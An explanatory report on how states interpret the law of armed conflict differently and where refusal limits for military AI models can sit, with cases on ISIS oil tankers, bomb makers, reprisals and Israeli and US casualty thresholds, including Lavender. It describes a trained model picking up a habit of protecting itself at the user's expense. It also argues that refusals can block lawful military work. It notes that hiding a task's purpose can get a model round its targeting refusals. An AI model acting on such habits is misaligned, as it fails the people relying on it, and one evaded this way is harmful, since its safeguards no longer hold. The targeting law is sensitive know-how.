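# How states differ on the lawful use of force, and what this means for limits built into military AI

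## The rules on attacks, and where limits on an AI model can sit

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states and armed groups fight, including whom and what they may attack, which weapons they may use, and how they must treat the people they capture. Governments broadly agree on its main rules, but they have not all joined the same treaties and they interpret some shared rules differently. One army may therefore lawfully bomb a target that its ally's lawyers would reject.

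These differences now matter to companies that sell AI. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that many customers, including armed forces, adapt to their own tasks. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) names Meta, Google, Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI as partners of the US military and of US allies such as Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Belgium. Of these five states, only the United States and Israel are not parties to the main treaty on attacks. Suppliers train some of their models to decline certain requests. A model keeps these refusal constraints wherever it is used, including in armies bound by different law.

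### Whether to fight, and how

International law has separate rules for going to war and for conduct during it. Under the first set, known as *jus ad bellum*, the UN Charter bars a state from threatening or using force against another state, except in self-defence or when the Security Council has authorised it. The second set, the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, applies to every side once fighting has begun, whoever started it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of war, explains in *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* that each side tends to claim it is the victim of aggression, so victims would go unprotected if the law applied only after the aggressor had been identified.

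A pilot in an invading air force can follow every rule on attacks even though the invasion itself breaks the UN Charter. An AI supplier would have to judge the customer's whole cause to refuse help with an unlawful war, but only one target, one weapon and one estimate of civilian harm to refuse help with an unlawful strike.

It is not always clear when the law of armed conflict applies. It applies only where there is an armed conflict, and no central authority determines who is a party to one, as *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations* (2014), an article on coalition warfare, points out. Allies can disagree about whether they are at war.

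### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains most of the written rules on attacks in wars between states. It places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack.

The first rule is distinction, which allows forces to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a school can qualify through its use, for example if a headquarters moves into it. If planners doubt whether a school or house is being used for military action, they must presume that it is not. Civilians lose their protection only while they participate directly in hostilities.

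Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack "which may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", or to injure civilians or damage their property, if that harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the planner could expect, even if the actual death toll turns out higher or lower. It sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths and gives no formula for weighing them against military advantage. Ten expected deaths may be excessive in an attack on a parked lorry but acceptable in one on the headquarters of an enemy army.

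Precautions are a separate duty that applies even to an attack that would satisfy the proportionality rule. Under Article 57, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

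An ammunition depot beside a block of flats is a military objective, so distinction permits an attack on it. The planner then estimates how many residents the blast would kill and weighs that against what the enemy would lose. Even if the harm is not excessive, the planner must ask whether a smaller bomb, or a strike when most residents are out, would achieve the same aim. Software can help with each of these steps, and it matters a good deal which step a model refuses. Refusing to propose targets might slow the attack, while refusing to estimate civilian deaths might leave the planner with a worse estimate without changing the attack.

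### Which states the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, usually by ratification. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 175 parties to Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). China joined in 1983, Britain in 1998 and France in 2001. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. Israel, India, Turkey, Indonesia and Singapore do not appear in the register. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members outside the protocol, according to Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US Military Academy, in *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024), a guide to the legal differences between the United States and its partners.

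Russia is still a party to Additional Protocol I. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1989 without any reservation, according to the treaty record kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. In October 2019 Russia withdrew only its standing acceptance of the International Fact-Finding Commission, a body under Article 90 that can enquire into alleged violations. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019) confirms that the withdrawal concerned the commission. The rules on attacks still bind Russia, but outside investigators have lost one way to check whether it follows them.

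Membership in the Protocol does not follow alliances. Russia, China, North Korea and Syria have accepted its rules on attacks as treaty law, but the United States, the strongest military power in NATO, has not. A supplier that copied its model's refusals from the Protocol would hold US forces to provisions that their government has deliberately declined to accept.

Customary law narrows this gap. The ICRC's *Customary IHL* explains that it comes from "a general practice accepted as law" and exists independently of any treaty. For a rule to be customary, states must follow it in practice because they believe the law requires it, so a restraint that an army adopts as policy does not count. The proportionality rule is customary, and Schmitt's Articles of War paper reports that the United States also recognises many of the Protocol's other provisions as custom. However, states disagree about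 which rules are customary. The ICRC counts the Protocol's ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment as customary, but the United States does not.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements arise because states have joined different treaties. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids, with narrow exceptions, an attack on a dam if the released water may cause severe losses among civilians, even if the dam is a military objective. The United States opposes the article. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, its official interpretation of the law, lists possible reasons for such an attack, such as cutting off electricity to enemy forces, and relies on the ordinary rules to protect civilians. Another example from Schmitt's paper is the Protocol's ban on soldiers posing as civilians to capture an enemy. In the US view, that ban binds only the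 parties to the Protocol, although US forces generally disfavour the practice.

States that accept the same words can still read them differently. The United States accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective but, unlike most states, takes it to include war-sustaining objects, such as oil sold to pay for a war. Interpretations of the proportionality rule also differ. If an army's field hospital stands next to a lawful target, the US manual generally leaves harm to wounded soldiers and military medics out of the calculation, while the ICRC includes it. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* compares the two positions and finds no consensus among states or scholars. Parties to the Protocol also have their own readings. Australia declared on ratifying that "military advantage" means the advantage from an attack considered as a whole, and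 that it includes the security of the attacking forces. That reading lets more count as military advantage than one that assesses each bomb alone.

Official wording can make such gaps look wider than they are. Under the US manual, the harm that counts is "immediate or direct", while under the Danish manual of 2020 it is harm that was foreseeable and caused by the attack. Yet the US manual's examples, as Just Security notes, include hospital patients who would die soon after a strike on a power station.

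Some states agree on the treaty and its meaning but still disagree over a particular strike. Two allies may interpret "excessive" the same way, yet one requires a general to approve any strike expected to kill more than a handful of civilians, while the other lets a more junior officer decide. Such a civilian casualty threshold is policy, and armed forces can write it into their rules of engagement, the directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. Those directives may be stricter than the law but must always stay within it, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) stresses.

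Allies also differ when they have different information. Austria ratified the Protocol on the understanding that the information actually available to a commander at the time is decisive. On that understanding, an ally with a drone over the building and an ally without one may reach opposite answers, and both may have acted lawfully.

Some of these disagreements are harder for software to handle than others. A supplier could list the treaties each country has joined in a table. If two governments interpret the same rule differently, the supplier has to choose between their interpretations. And when governments differ on thresholds or facts, the model cannot reach the right answer unless the customer gives it the thresholds and the intelligence.

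### Five places for a limit

A limit on what a model will do can be built into the model, built into the systems around it, or set out in written rules. Where the limit sits determines who can change it later, and whether it still works when an army runs the model on its own computers, where the supplier can't see how it is used.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | On the customer's own computers |
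|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The supplier, by further training; so can anyone else who holds the model's parameters and can retrain it | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Filter around the model | Whoever operates the filter | Works only if the customer keeps it running |
| Customer's settings | The customer, within the supplier's bounds | Wholly in the customer's hands |
| Usage policy | The supplier, normally alone | Applies on paper, but the supplier may not see a breach |
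| Contract | Supplier and customer together | Same weakness as the usage policy |

A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how a developer wants such limits to work. It describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses such principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, one of which rules out meaningful help with attacks using biological weapons.

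For most other matters Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgement, and its reasons bear on military law. Fixed rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate into misbehaving, but they fail in unforeseen situations. Training a model in one narrow behaviour can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Askell and colleagues imagine a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. The model may pick up a broader habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. They offer this as their present understanding and give no measurements. If they are right, training a model to refuse one disputed class of targets might also make it more likely to refuse undisputed ones.

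Trained limits are also not fully uniform. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and says it has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit it. Two customers of one company may therefore be using models that refuse different requests.

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what its operator wants blocked. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud. The company keeps control of its "safety stack", including the classifiers, which are programs that sort permitted uses from forbidden ones. A supplier can update a classifier without retraining the model, and in principle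 could run a different one for each country. An army that accepts this arrangement lets a company's software inspect its requests.

The customer's settings are the standing instructions, documents and tools that a customer attaches to the model. Anthropic calls this customer an operator, as distinct from the users who type the questions, and wants Claude to respect an operator's reasonable decisions about its own product. A defence ministry could use these settings to load its military manual, treaty obligations and casualty thresholds. The settings are the easiest place to accommodate national differences, but only within the trained limits, and an operator's instruction is not meant to lift a hard constraint.

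The usage policy is the supplier's written list of what customers may and may not do. Suppliers do rewrite such commitments. Assaad and Dorsey observe that Meta and Google quietly dropped long-standing promises to keep their AI out of weapons and surveillance. A written rule also doesn't block anything by itself. OpenAI makes this point in accusing rival laboratories of reducing technical safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The company was defending its own deal, but the point is sound because a supplier can enforce a policy only against breaches it can detect.

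Both parties must agree to change a contract, but they can do so quickly. OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February 2026, and by 2 March the two sides had added wording on domestic surveillance. The agreement's central term allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". This is a version of the "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits.

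Such a clause ties the limit to one state's law. The passages OpenAI has published refer to the US Constitution, US statutes, an executive order and the department's own directives. If the Dutch defence ministry signed the same clause, "lawful" would cover a different set of attacks. The customer may also influence what the limit means, because the contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes that policy. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

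### Advice to people, and weapons that select targets

The effect of a refusal depends on what the model does as well as where the limit sits. A decision-support system sorts intelligence, proposes targets or estimates damage, and a person decides what to do. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* (2026) discusses reports that the US military used Claude for targeting decisions in its war with Iran. Those reports appear to concern a decision-support system.

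OpenAI argues that its agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on an "edge" device, a computer on or near the weapon. This is a good argument for a drone that has to fly without a radio link, but a weaker one for a weapon that keeps its link, since a model on a distant server could choose the target and send the order. Preventing this depends on the ban on directing such weapons.

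Commanders who use decision-support software remain legally responsible for verifying targets and judging proportionality, but in practice their share of the decision can shrink. Assaad and Dorsey point to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generated large volumes of targeting data in Gaza, and warn that speed encourages people to rely on output they have not verified. Their evidence on Gaza comes from press reporting, but the risk they describe does not depend on the details of those two systems. An officer who approves proposals faster than anyone could check them has little chance to make the decision the law requires.

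The use of a system can also change over time. Project Maven, a US military programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a shift should trigger a new legal review, in which a state checks whether its own weapon or method of warfare is lawful. A similar shift can bypass a model's refusals. A model that declines to "select targets" may still rank a list of buildings by their importance to the enemy if nobody tells it what the list is for.

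When a decision-support model refuses a task, a person can do it by hand or try another model. An autonomous weapon in the middle of an attack may have nobody to take over, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it holds fire or does something else when the software refuses.

In a coalition, a member state can withhold its forces from an action that its own law forbids. Officers call this playing the red card, and commanders then adjust the operation, as Schmitt's Articles of War paper describes. The state is applying its own law to its own forces, whereas a refusal trained into a shared model applies the supplier's choice to every army that uses the model, including armies whose law permits the action. Each dispute between states therefore raises the questions of whether a refusal would hold one army to its own law or merely stop another from doing what its law allows, and whether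 any one set of refusals could suit both.

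## What may be attacked: oil convoys, bomb makers and members of armed groups

The US Treasury estimated that in the autumn of 2015 the Islamic State, an armed group that held the main oil fields of eastern Syria, was earning about $40 million a month from oil. The United States set out to stop the trade by bombing it. *Syria*, a teaching case by Khairullin in the ICRC's online casebook, collects press reports on the campaign.

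On 21 October US and allied aircraft hit 26 targets in the Omar field, which earned the group between $1.7 million and $5.1 million a month. Earlier raids had stopped production for only days at a time. Commanders wanted to disable installations for six months to a year, so they aimed at parts that take a long time to replace, such as fuel separators and pumping equipment.

Until 16 November 2015, the United States had not attacked the Islamic State's tanker trucks in Syria, more than 1,000 of them, for fear of killing civilians. That day two F-15s dropped leaflets warning drivers to abandon their vehicles. About an hour later, four A-10 attack planes and two AC-130 gunships struck a group of 295 trucks and destroyed 116. Pilots saw several drivers run to a tent and did not fire on it, and officials had no immediate reports of civilian casualties.

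Colonel Steven Warren, the coalition's spokesman, said the drivers were "probably just civilians", but also called them "absolutely legitimate military targets" because of where they were and what they were doing. Whether the drivers could lawfully be targeted is a separate question from whether the trucks could be, because civilians do not become targets by being near one. Civilian drivers would be legitimate targets only if driving the trucks was itself direct participation in hostilities.

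### Whether an oil truck is a military objective

The dispute is over Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, under which an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* notes that states widely accept this definition as customary law in conflicts with armed groups too. The United States and its allies were therefore interpreting the same definition.

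All states agree that military objectives include the things armies fight with and the factories that make weapons. The American reading adds war-sustaining objects, which Schmitt's Articles of War paper describes as those the enemy needs to keep its war effort going. Section 5.6.8 of the *Law of War Manual* lists "economic objects associated with military operations or with war-supporting or war-sustaining industries". Under the majority reading, an object must contribute fairly immediately and directly to military action, and export income is too remote a contribution.

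Whether a tanker may be attacked depends on where its fuel is going. A truck carrying diesel for the group's armoured vehicles is a military objective on either reading, because of its use. If the truck is carrying crude to a buyer, it contributes only money, and a Just Security analysis of the 2015 strikes concluded that the definition could be stretched to cover the tankers only if one accepts war-sustaining targets. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, writes that President Obama embraced what many international lawyers had long regarded as off-limits.

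The majority's best argument is that the US reading has no obvious limit. An exercise in Khairullin's casebook compares an arms factory with a furniture factory whose profits buy arms. If the furniture factory qualifies as a military objective, so does nearly every business that pays tax to a government at war, and the distinction between civilian and military objects loses most of its use. The article's wording also supports the majority, since it refers to "military action", not to the war effort or the economy.

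The best American reply is that the treaty contains no exemption for exports. W. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, makes this case in Articles of War's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026). The test is whether an object contributes effectively to military action, and that contribution can sometimes be traced even when oil is first turned into cash. The United States adds that cutting off the money may shorten a war and so spare civilians. It also has a precedent from the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed raw cotton that the Confederacy exported to pay for arms.

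The evidence that the oil campaign met the test is mixed. *Follow the Money* (Miller and Corey 2017) quotes Defense Secretary Ashton Carter as saying in April 2016 that the attacks on the group's economic infrastructure were strangling its ability to pay its fighters. That is a military effect, though Carter was defending his own campaign. He also credited the attacks with undermining the group's ability to govern, a political gain that does not count under the definition. At the start of the campaign, commanders had warned that the group's financial reserves might delay the impact. A delayed advantage can still be definite, but it is harder to show before an attack, when the law requires the judgement.

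Other governments' reactions to the strikes can also shape customary law. The Jerusalem Post's *The bombing of ISIS oil fields and what it means for Israel* argued that states seemed not to be objecting and that their silence could help establish the American reading as law. That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because few governments had reason to defend the Islamic State's income, and some may have kept quiet because they thought the oil was fuelling the group's vehicles, not because they accepted the American reading.

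### The limits of the American reading

According to Biggerstaff, US lawyers do not presume that anything earning revenue is a military objective, but look for a traceable connection to military action in each case. Biggerstaff quotes a former Defense Department general counsel, who said that each additional link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage less certain, and the object less likely to qualify. It would therefore be a mistake to program the US position as "oil is a target". Biggerstaff's account is sympathetic, and the manual's wording is looser, but recent practice gives the account some support.

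During the 2026 war with Iran, US forces bombed mine and missile stores on Kharg Island but not its oil installations. *Targeting Enemy Logistics* treats this as consistent with a narrow use of the war-sustaining idea. It also acknowledges a more practical explanation, which is that destroying the installations would have removed about 90% of Iran's oil export capacity and disrupted the world economy.

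Money can also be more directly connected to the fighting than oil is. Israel attacked branches of al-Qard al-Hassan, a de facto bank in Lebanon, and said that the armed group Hezbollah used funds held there to buy weapons and pay fighters. Amnesty International called for an investigation of the strikes as possible war crimes. According to a Just Security article, there is little doubt that the holdings were military objectives if Israel's account is true. The dispute is mainly about the facts, and a lawyer who rejects the war-sustaining reading might still accept the target as lawful.

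Ukraine does not fit a simple division between America and Europe. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, yet reports described at least 40 Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil infrastructure between January and early July 2026. After drones hit the Moscow refinery in June, Ukraine's representative at the UN defended the attack by saying that the refinery produced fuel for Russian tanks and combat aircraft. That argument works on the majority reading, but strikes on export ports are harder to justify. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining account for around 90% of Russia's defence budget, and Biggerstaff thinks such dependence makes a link to military operations easier to prove. He finds too little public evidence to reach a conclusion about facilities that Ukraine may have struck only to cut revenue.

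The status of a refinery can also change during a campaign. Article 52(2) covers an object's expected future use, which it calls "purpose", as well as its present use. As Ukraine destroys the refineries that supply the Russian army, a commercial refinery becomes a more likely substitute and may turn into a military objective before it sells the army any fuel. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict, went further and held that oil installations of every kind are military objectives by their nature. Yet Schmitt cites Dinstein for the view that war-sustaining objects are generally too remote to qualify. A supplier therefore could not settle which refineries are lawful targets by training a model on a list of protected facilities or on the work of one respected author.

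### Bomb makers and members of armed groups

The United States accepts as customary law the rule that civilians lose protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but it rejects some conclusions of the ICRC's 2009 guidance on what the phrase means. Schmitt's Articles of War paper identifies disagreements over how directly a person's conduct must cause harm, whether belonging to an armed group is enough to lose protection, and how long the loss lasts. The table applies the US and ICRC views to particular people.

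| Person and moment | ICRC guidance | US manual |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian building roadside bombs in a workshop in the area of operations | Keeps protection | May be attacked |
| A civilian laying one of the bombs | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| The same civilian at home, between bombs laid every few nights | Keeps protection until the next act | May be attacked while the series continues |
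| A cook who belongs to a hostile armed group | Keeps protection | May be attacked as a member |

The United States and the ICRC both require a direct causal link between a person's conduct and harm to the enemy's military operations or capacity, but they disagree on whether making a bomb meets that test. Under the US manual it does, because the link exists where acts "effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations". The ICRC, and states that share its narrow approach, consider building the device too far removed from the explosion. Supporters of the narrow view argue that a worker in an ordinary arms factory is also a civilian, and that it is hard to say why a workshop should differ. The United States would answer that a person making improvised bombs near the front is part of the operation in a way that a factory worker far behind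 it is not.

The two approaches differ less in practice than in law. Both treat a workshop that makes weapons as a military objective, so a pilot may be able to bomb it with the bomb maker inside. The ICRC's approach counts the bomb maker's death as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment, while the American approach does not and could also allow the pilot to attack the bomb maker at home.

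Timing matters most for people who fight now and then. The ICRC's position stays close to the treaty's phrase "for such time as" and avoids killing people for what they are expected to do later. The United States objects that this creates a "revolving door of protection", because someone who lays bombs at night regains immunity every morning, while the soldiers on patrol can be attacked at any time. The US view treats a recurring series of acts as one period of participation. This requires a test for when the series ends, however, and a person who has quietly stopped may have no way to tell a distant drone crew.

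Fighters in organised armed groups resemble soldiers, whom an enemy may attack even when they are asleep. The ICRC accepts that members with a "continuous combat function" may be attacked in the same way, and Denmark's military manual adopts this test. Other members lose protection only while they participate directly in hostilities. The ICRC's narrow view of causation suggests that Danish lawyers would hesitate over a member who only builds bombs, while American lawyers could rely on membership alone. The strongest US argument is that an army cook in uniform is a lawful target, so a guerrilla cook should not have more protection. The reply is that uniforms show who belongs to an army, while armed groups often have no uniforms or identity cards. US doctrine therefore allows circumstantial evidence of membership and can treat people who never formally joined as members. Mistaken inferences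 about membership have worse consequences when more kinds of members may be attacked.

This difference would affect a model that helps an intelligence analyst list the members of an armed group. For an American analyst, the list could include the group's cook and be correct under US law. The same list would mislead a Danish analyst unless it separated people by what they do. A model trained to refuse to identify individual members would leave the cook off both lists, but it would also leave off the commander, whom both armies may attack.

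### When nobody is sure

Most intelligence leaves some doubt. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to treat people as civilians when in doubt, and it applies a similar presumption to houses and schools. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the first edition of the US manual, in 2015, asserted that customary law contained no such presumption for people. The reason it gave, quoted in another Articles of War commentary, was that a presumption would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". That edition still ruled out attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds.

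On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual, reversing its position on the presumption of civilian status. Under the revised manual, commanders have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports a rewritten section on assessing information and a new one on feasible precautions to verify targets. The Department of Defense presented the revision as a clarification. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University site, called it a mistake that could endanger both groups.

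Military lawyers had a narrower complaint. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, notes that targeting almost always involves doubt, and that the revision doesn't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. All the practitioners its author had spoken to disliked the change, although that is an informal sample. The complaint is fair even when people make the decision, but it is especially serious for software. An officer can weigh a drone video against an informant's report without putting a number on the result, whereas a program that flags or withholds targets needs a threshold, which a programmer will have to choose if the law doesn't set one.

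The revision seems to have survived the change of government. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (April 2026), another Duke post, described the manual as unchanged by either Trump administration. The edit to the manual narrowed a gap between the United States and its allies. A model trained in 2022 to reproduce the American position would have given the wrong answer a year later, until someone retrained it or loaded the new text.

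### The British exception for reprisals

Britain has stated an exception even to the ban on attacking civilian objects, which looks like the safest limit to train into any model. The exception concerns reprisals, which are acts that would normally violate the law of armed conflict but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating that law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects, among others, but Britain joined it with a reservation that keeps the option open.

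Britain's reservation applies if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects. Britain may then take measures that the relevant articles otherwise prohibit, but only to compel the enemy to stop. It may do so only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning, and the decision must come from "the highest level of government". The United States also rejects a blanket ban on reprisals. It argues that the threat of reprisals can deter violations, but it calls them an extreme measure and sets its own strict conditions. The 1949 Geneva Conventions still forbid both countries from taking reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded and medical staff.

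A supplier should probably still make its model refuse such requests. The model cannot tell whether a prime minister has authorised a reprisal or a junior officer has just typed that one has, and if the claim were enough to get an answer, anyone could make it. Refusing would block something that Britain regards as lawful in an extreme case. But such a reprisal needs a formal warning and the head of government's approval, which leaves time for people to plan it themselves. A limit that is stricter than the law therefore does little harm here, though it would do more harm if applied to attacks on fuel trucks.

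### One request from two advisers

Suppose drones have photographed 60 tanker trucks in a yard that an armed group controls. Intelligence indicates that 15 carry diesel to the group's armoured vehicles and 30 carry crude to foreign buyers. Nobody knows what the other 15 are used for. An American legal adviser and a European one, whose government follows the majority reading, each ask the same model to rank the trucks as targets.

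If the model refuses, neither adviser gets help with the 15 diesel trucks, which are military objectives under both governments' law. The American also gets no help with the crude tankers, some of which US law may allow forces to attack. The refusal also protects the drivers less than it seems to, because without the sorting the advisers wanted, a hurried staff might treat all 60 trucks alike.

If the model answers with a single list, the order will depend on how it measures value. A ranking by lost revenue could put the largest crude tankers first, and the European adviser would receive a list headed by trucks that her government considers civilian. Her problem might remain even if the Americans did the bombing. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains that the same conduct can be lawful for one coalition member and unlawful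 for another, and that a state may be responsible for aiding another's unlawful act. A state may also be responsible for its own troops when they serve under a foreign commander. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands*, the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq to the Netherlands although they were under a British headquarters' operational control.

The revenue ranking would be wrong for the American too. It ignores whether the money from each shipment can be traced to military operations, and it ranks the 15 unknown trucks, which both advisers should start by presuming civilian. The supplier could instead train the model to leave out every truck carrying crude for sale. That would suit the European, but the American would get a shorter list and couldn't tell from it that the supplier's reading of Article 52(2) had removed trucks.

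## How many civilian deaths are excessive: Israeli and US strike thresholds

The proportionality rule does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive, so some armies have set their own civilian casualty thresholds. Reporters have documented in some detail the thresholds Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iraq and Syria.

### Israel's limits in Gaza

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each air strike on Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) disclosed the order in the New York Times. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

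Israeli protocols have four levels of risk. Level Zero allows no risk to civilians, and Levels One, Two and Three allow up to five, ten and 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. On 7 October an order made Level Three the standard for strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders. The list of targets also grew to include money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

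On 8 October a further order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a cap, but Michael Schmitt told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might take it for a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later. To target a few Hamas leaders, senior generals or politicians approved strikes that each endangered more than 100 civilians. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that one such strike, on the commander Ibrahim Biari, killed at least 125 other people.

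The army later tightened its rules, and from 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. Kingsley found that these rules were still far looser than those before the war.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) had reported similar numbers eight months earlier, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One recalled a limit of 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and another recalled 15. A senior officer said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. The two investigations support each other, but both rely mainly on anonymous insiders, some of whom may have spoken to both.

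The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law in a conflict "hardly comparable to other theaters of hostilities worldwide". The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the limit covered every suspected junior fighter, with no case-by-case weighing of harm against advantage, but in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army states that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target. If officers made that assessment, the figure of 20 only determined who could approve a strike, but if they skipped it, they did not apply the proportionality rule.

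### Lavender and the count of who was at home

According to these officers, the Israeli software Lavender supplied many of the names. It analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Its developers gave it data on known members, and it looked for people with similar traits, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known fighter. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

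The army approved wide use of the ratings after intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not members. The true number may have been higher, since one officer said that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. The same officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

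The army denies using AI to identify fighters. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must verify each target independently. Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

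Misidentifying someone as a fighter also distorts the proportionality assessment, because attacking that person brings no military advantage to weigh against the neighbours' deaths. The estimate of how many neighbours were present was also unreliable. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as the surrounding area.

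On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had fled, so the formula would have predicted only a handful of people inside, but relatives had moved in and 52 were there. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The phone network had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

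Human Rights Watch (2024) distrusts such counts because signals from phone masts locate a handset only roughly, and power cuts and damaged networks make the location less accurate still. Population data that the organisation found on an Israeli military website matched a ten-year-old census. From November 2023, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong. With estimates this unreliable, a limit of 20 civilian deaths did not restrain officers in practice, since they could comply with it and still kill 42 people.

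### American cut-off values

The United States began to set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths after it failed to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, an Air Force officer who then headed a drone operations cell, told the trade publication Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, later held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A commander with a limit of six civilian deaths could then carry out a strike expected to kill four without further argument from lawyers.

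BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, as the number of civilian casualties an operation can sustain without approval from senior leaders. Officers were using the term by 2011. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the campaign against the Islamic State it was zero for most targets, while for Osama bin Laden it was 30. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) argued that the limit varied by region for political reasons, and that it was zero in Afghanistan because civilian deaths strained relations with the Afghan government.

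American commanders could exceed these limits with permission. Military Times (2016) reported that the United States had become more tolerant of civilian casualties in its air war on the Islamic State. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15. Austin told him every time to do as he saw best. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians went to a four-star general for approval, while in Gaza a mid-ranking officer could approve one expected to kill 20. But Gersten's account suggests that the American limit seldom stopped a strike once he had asked.

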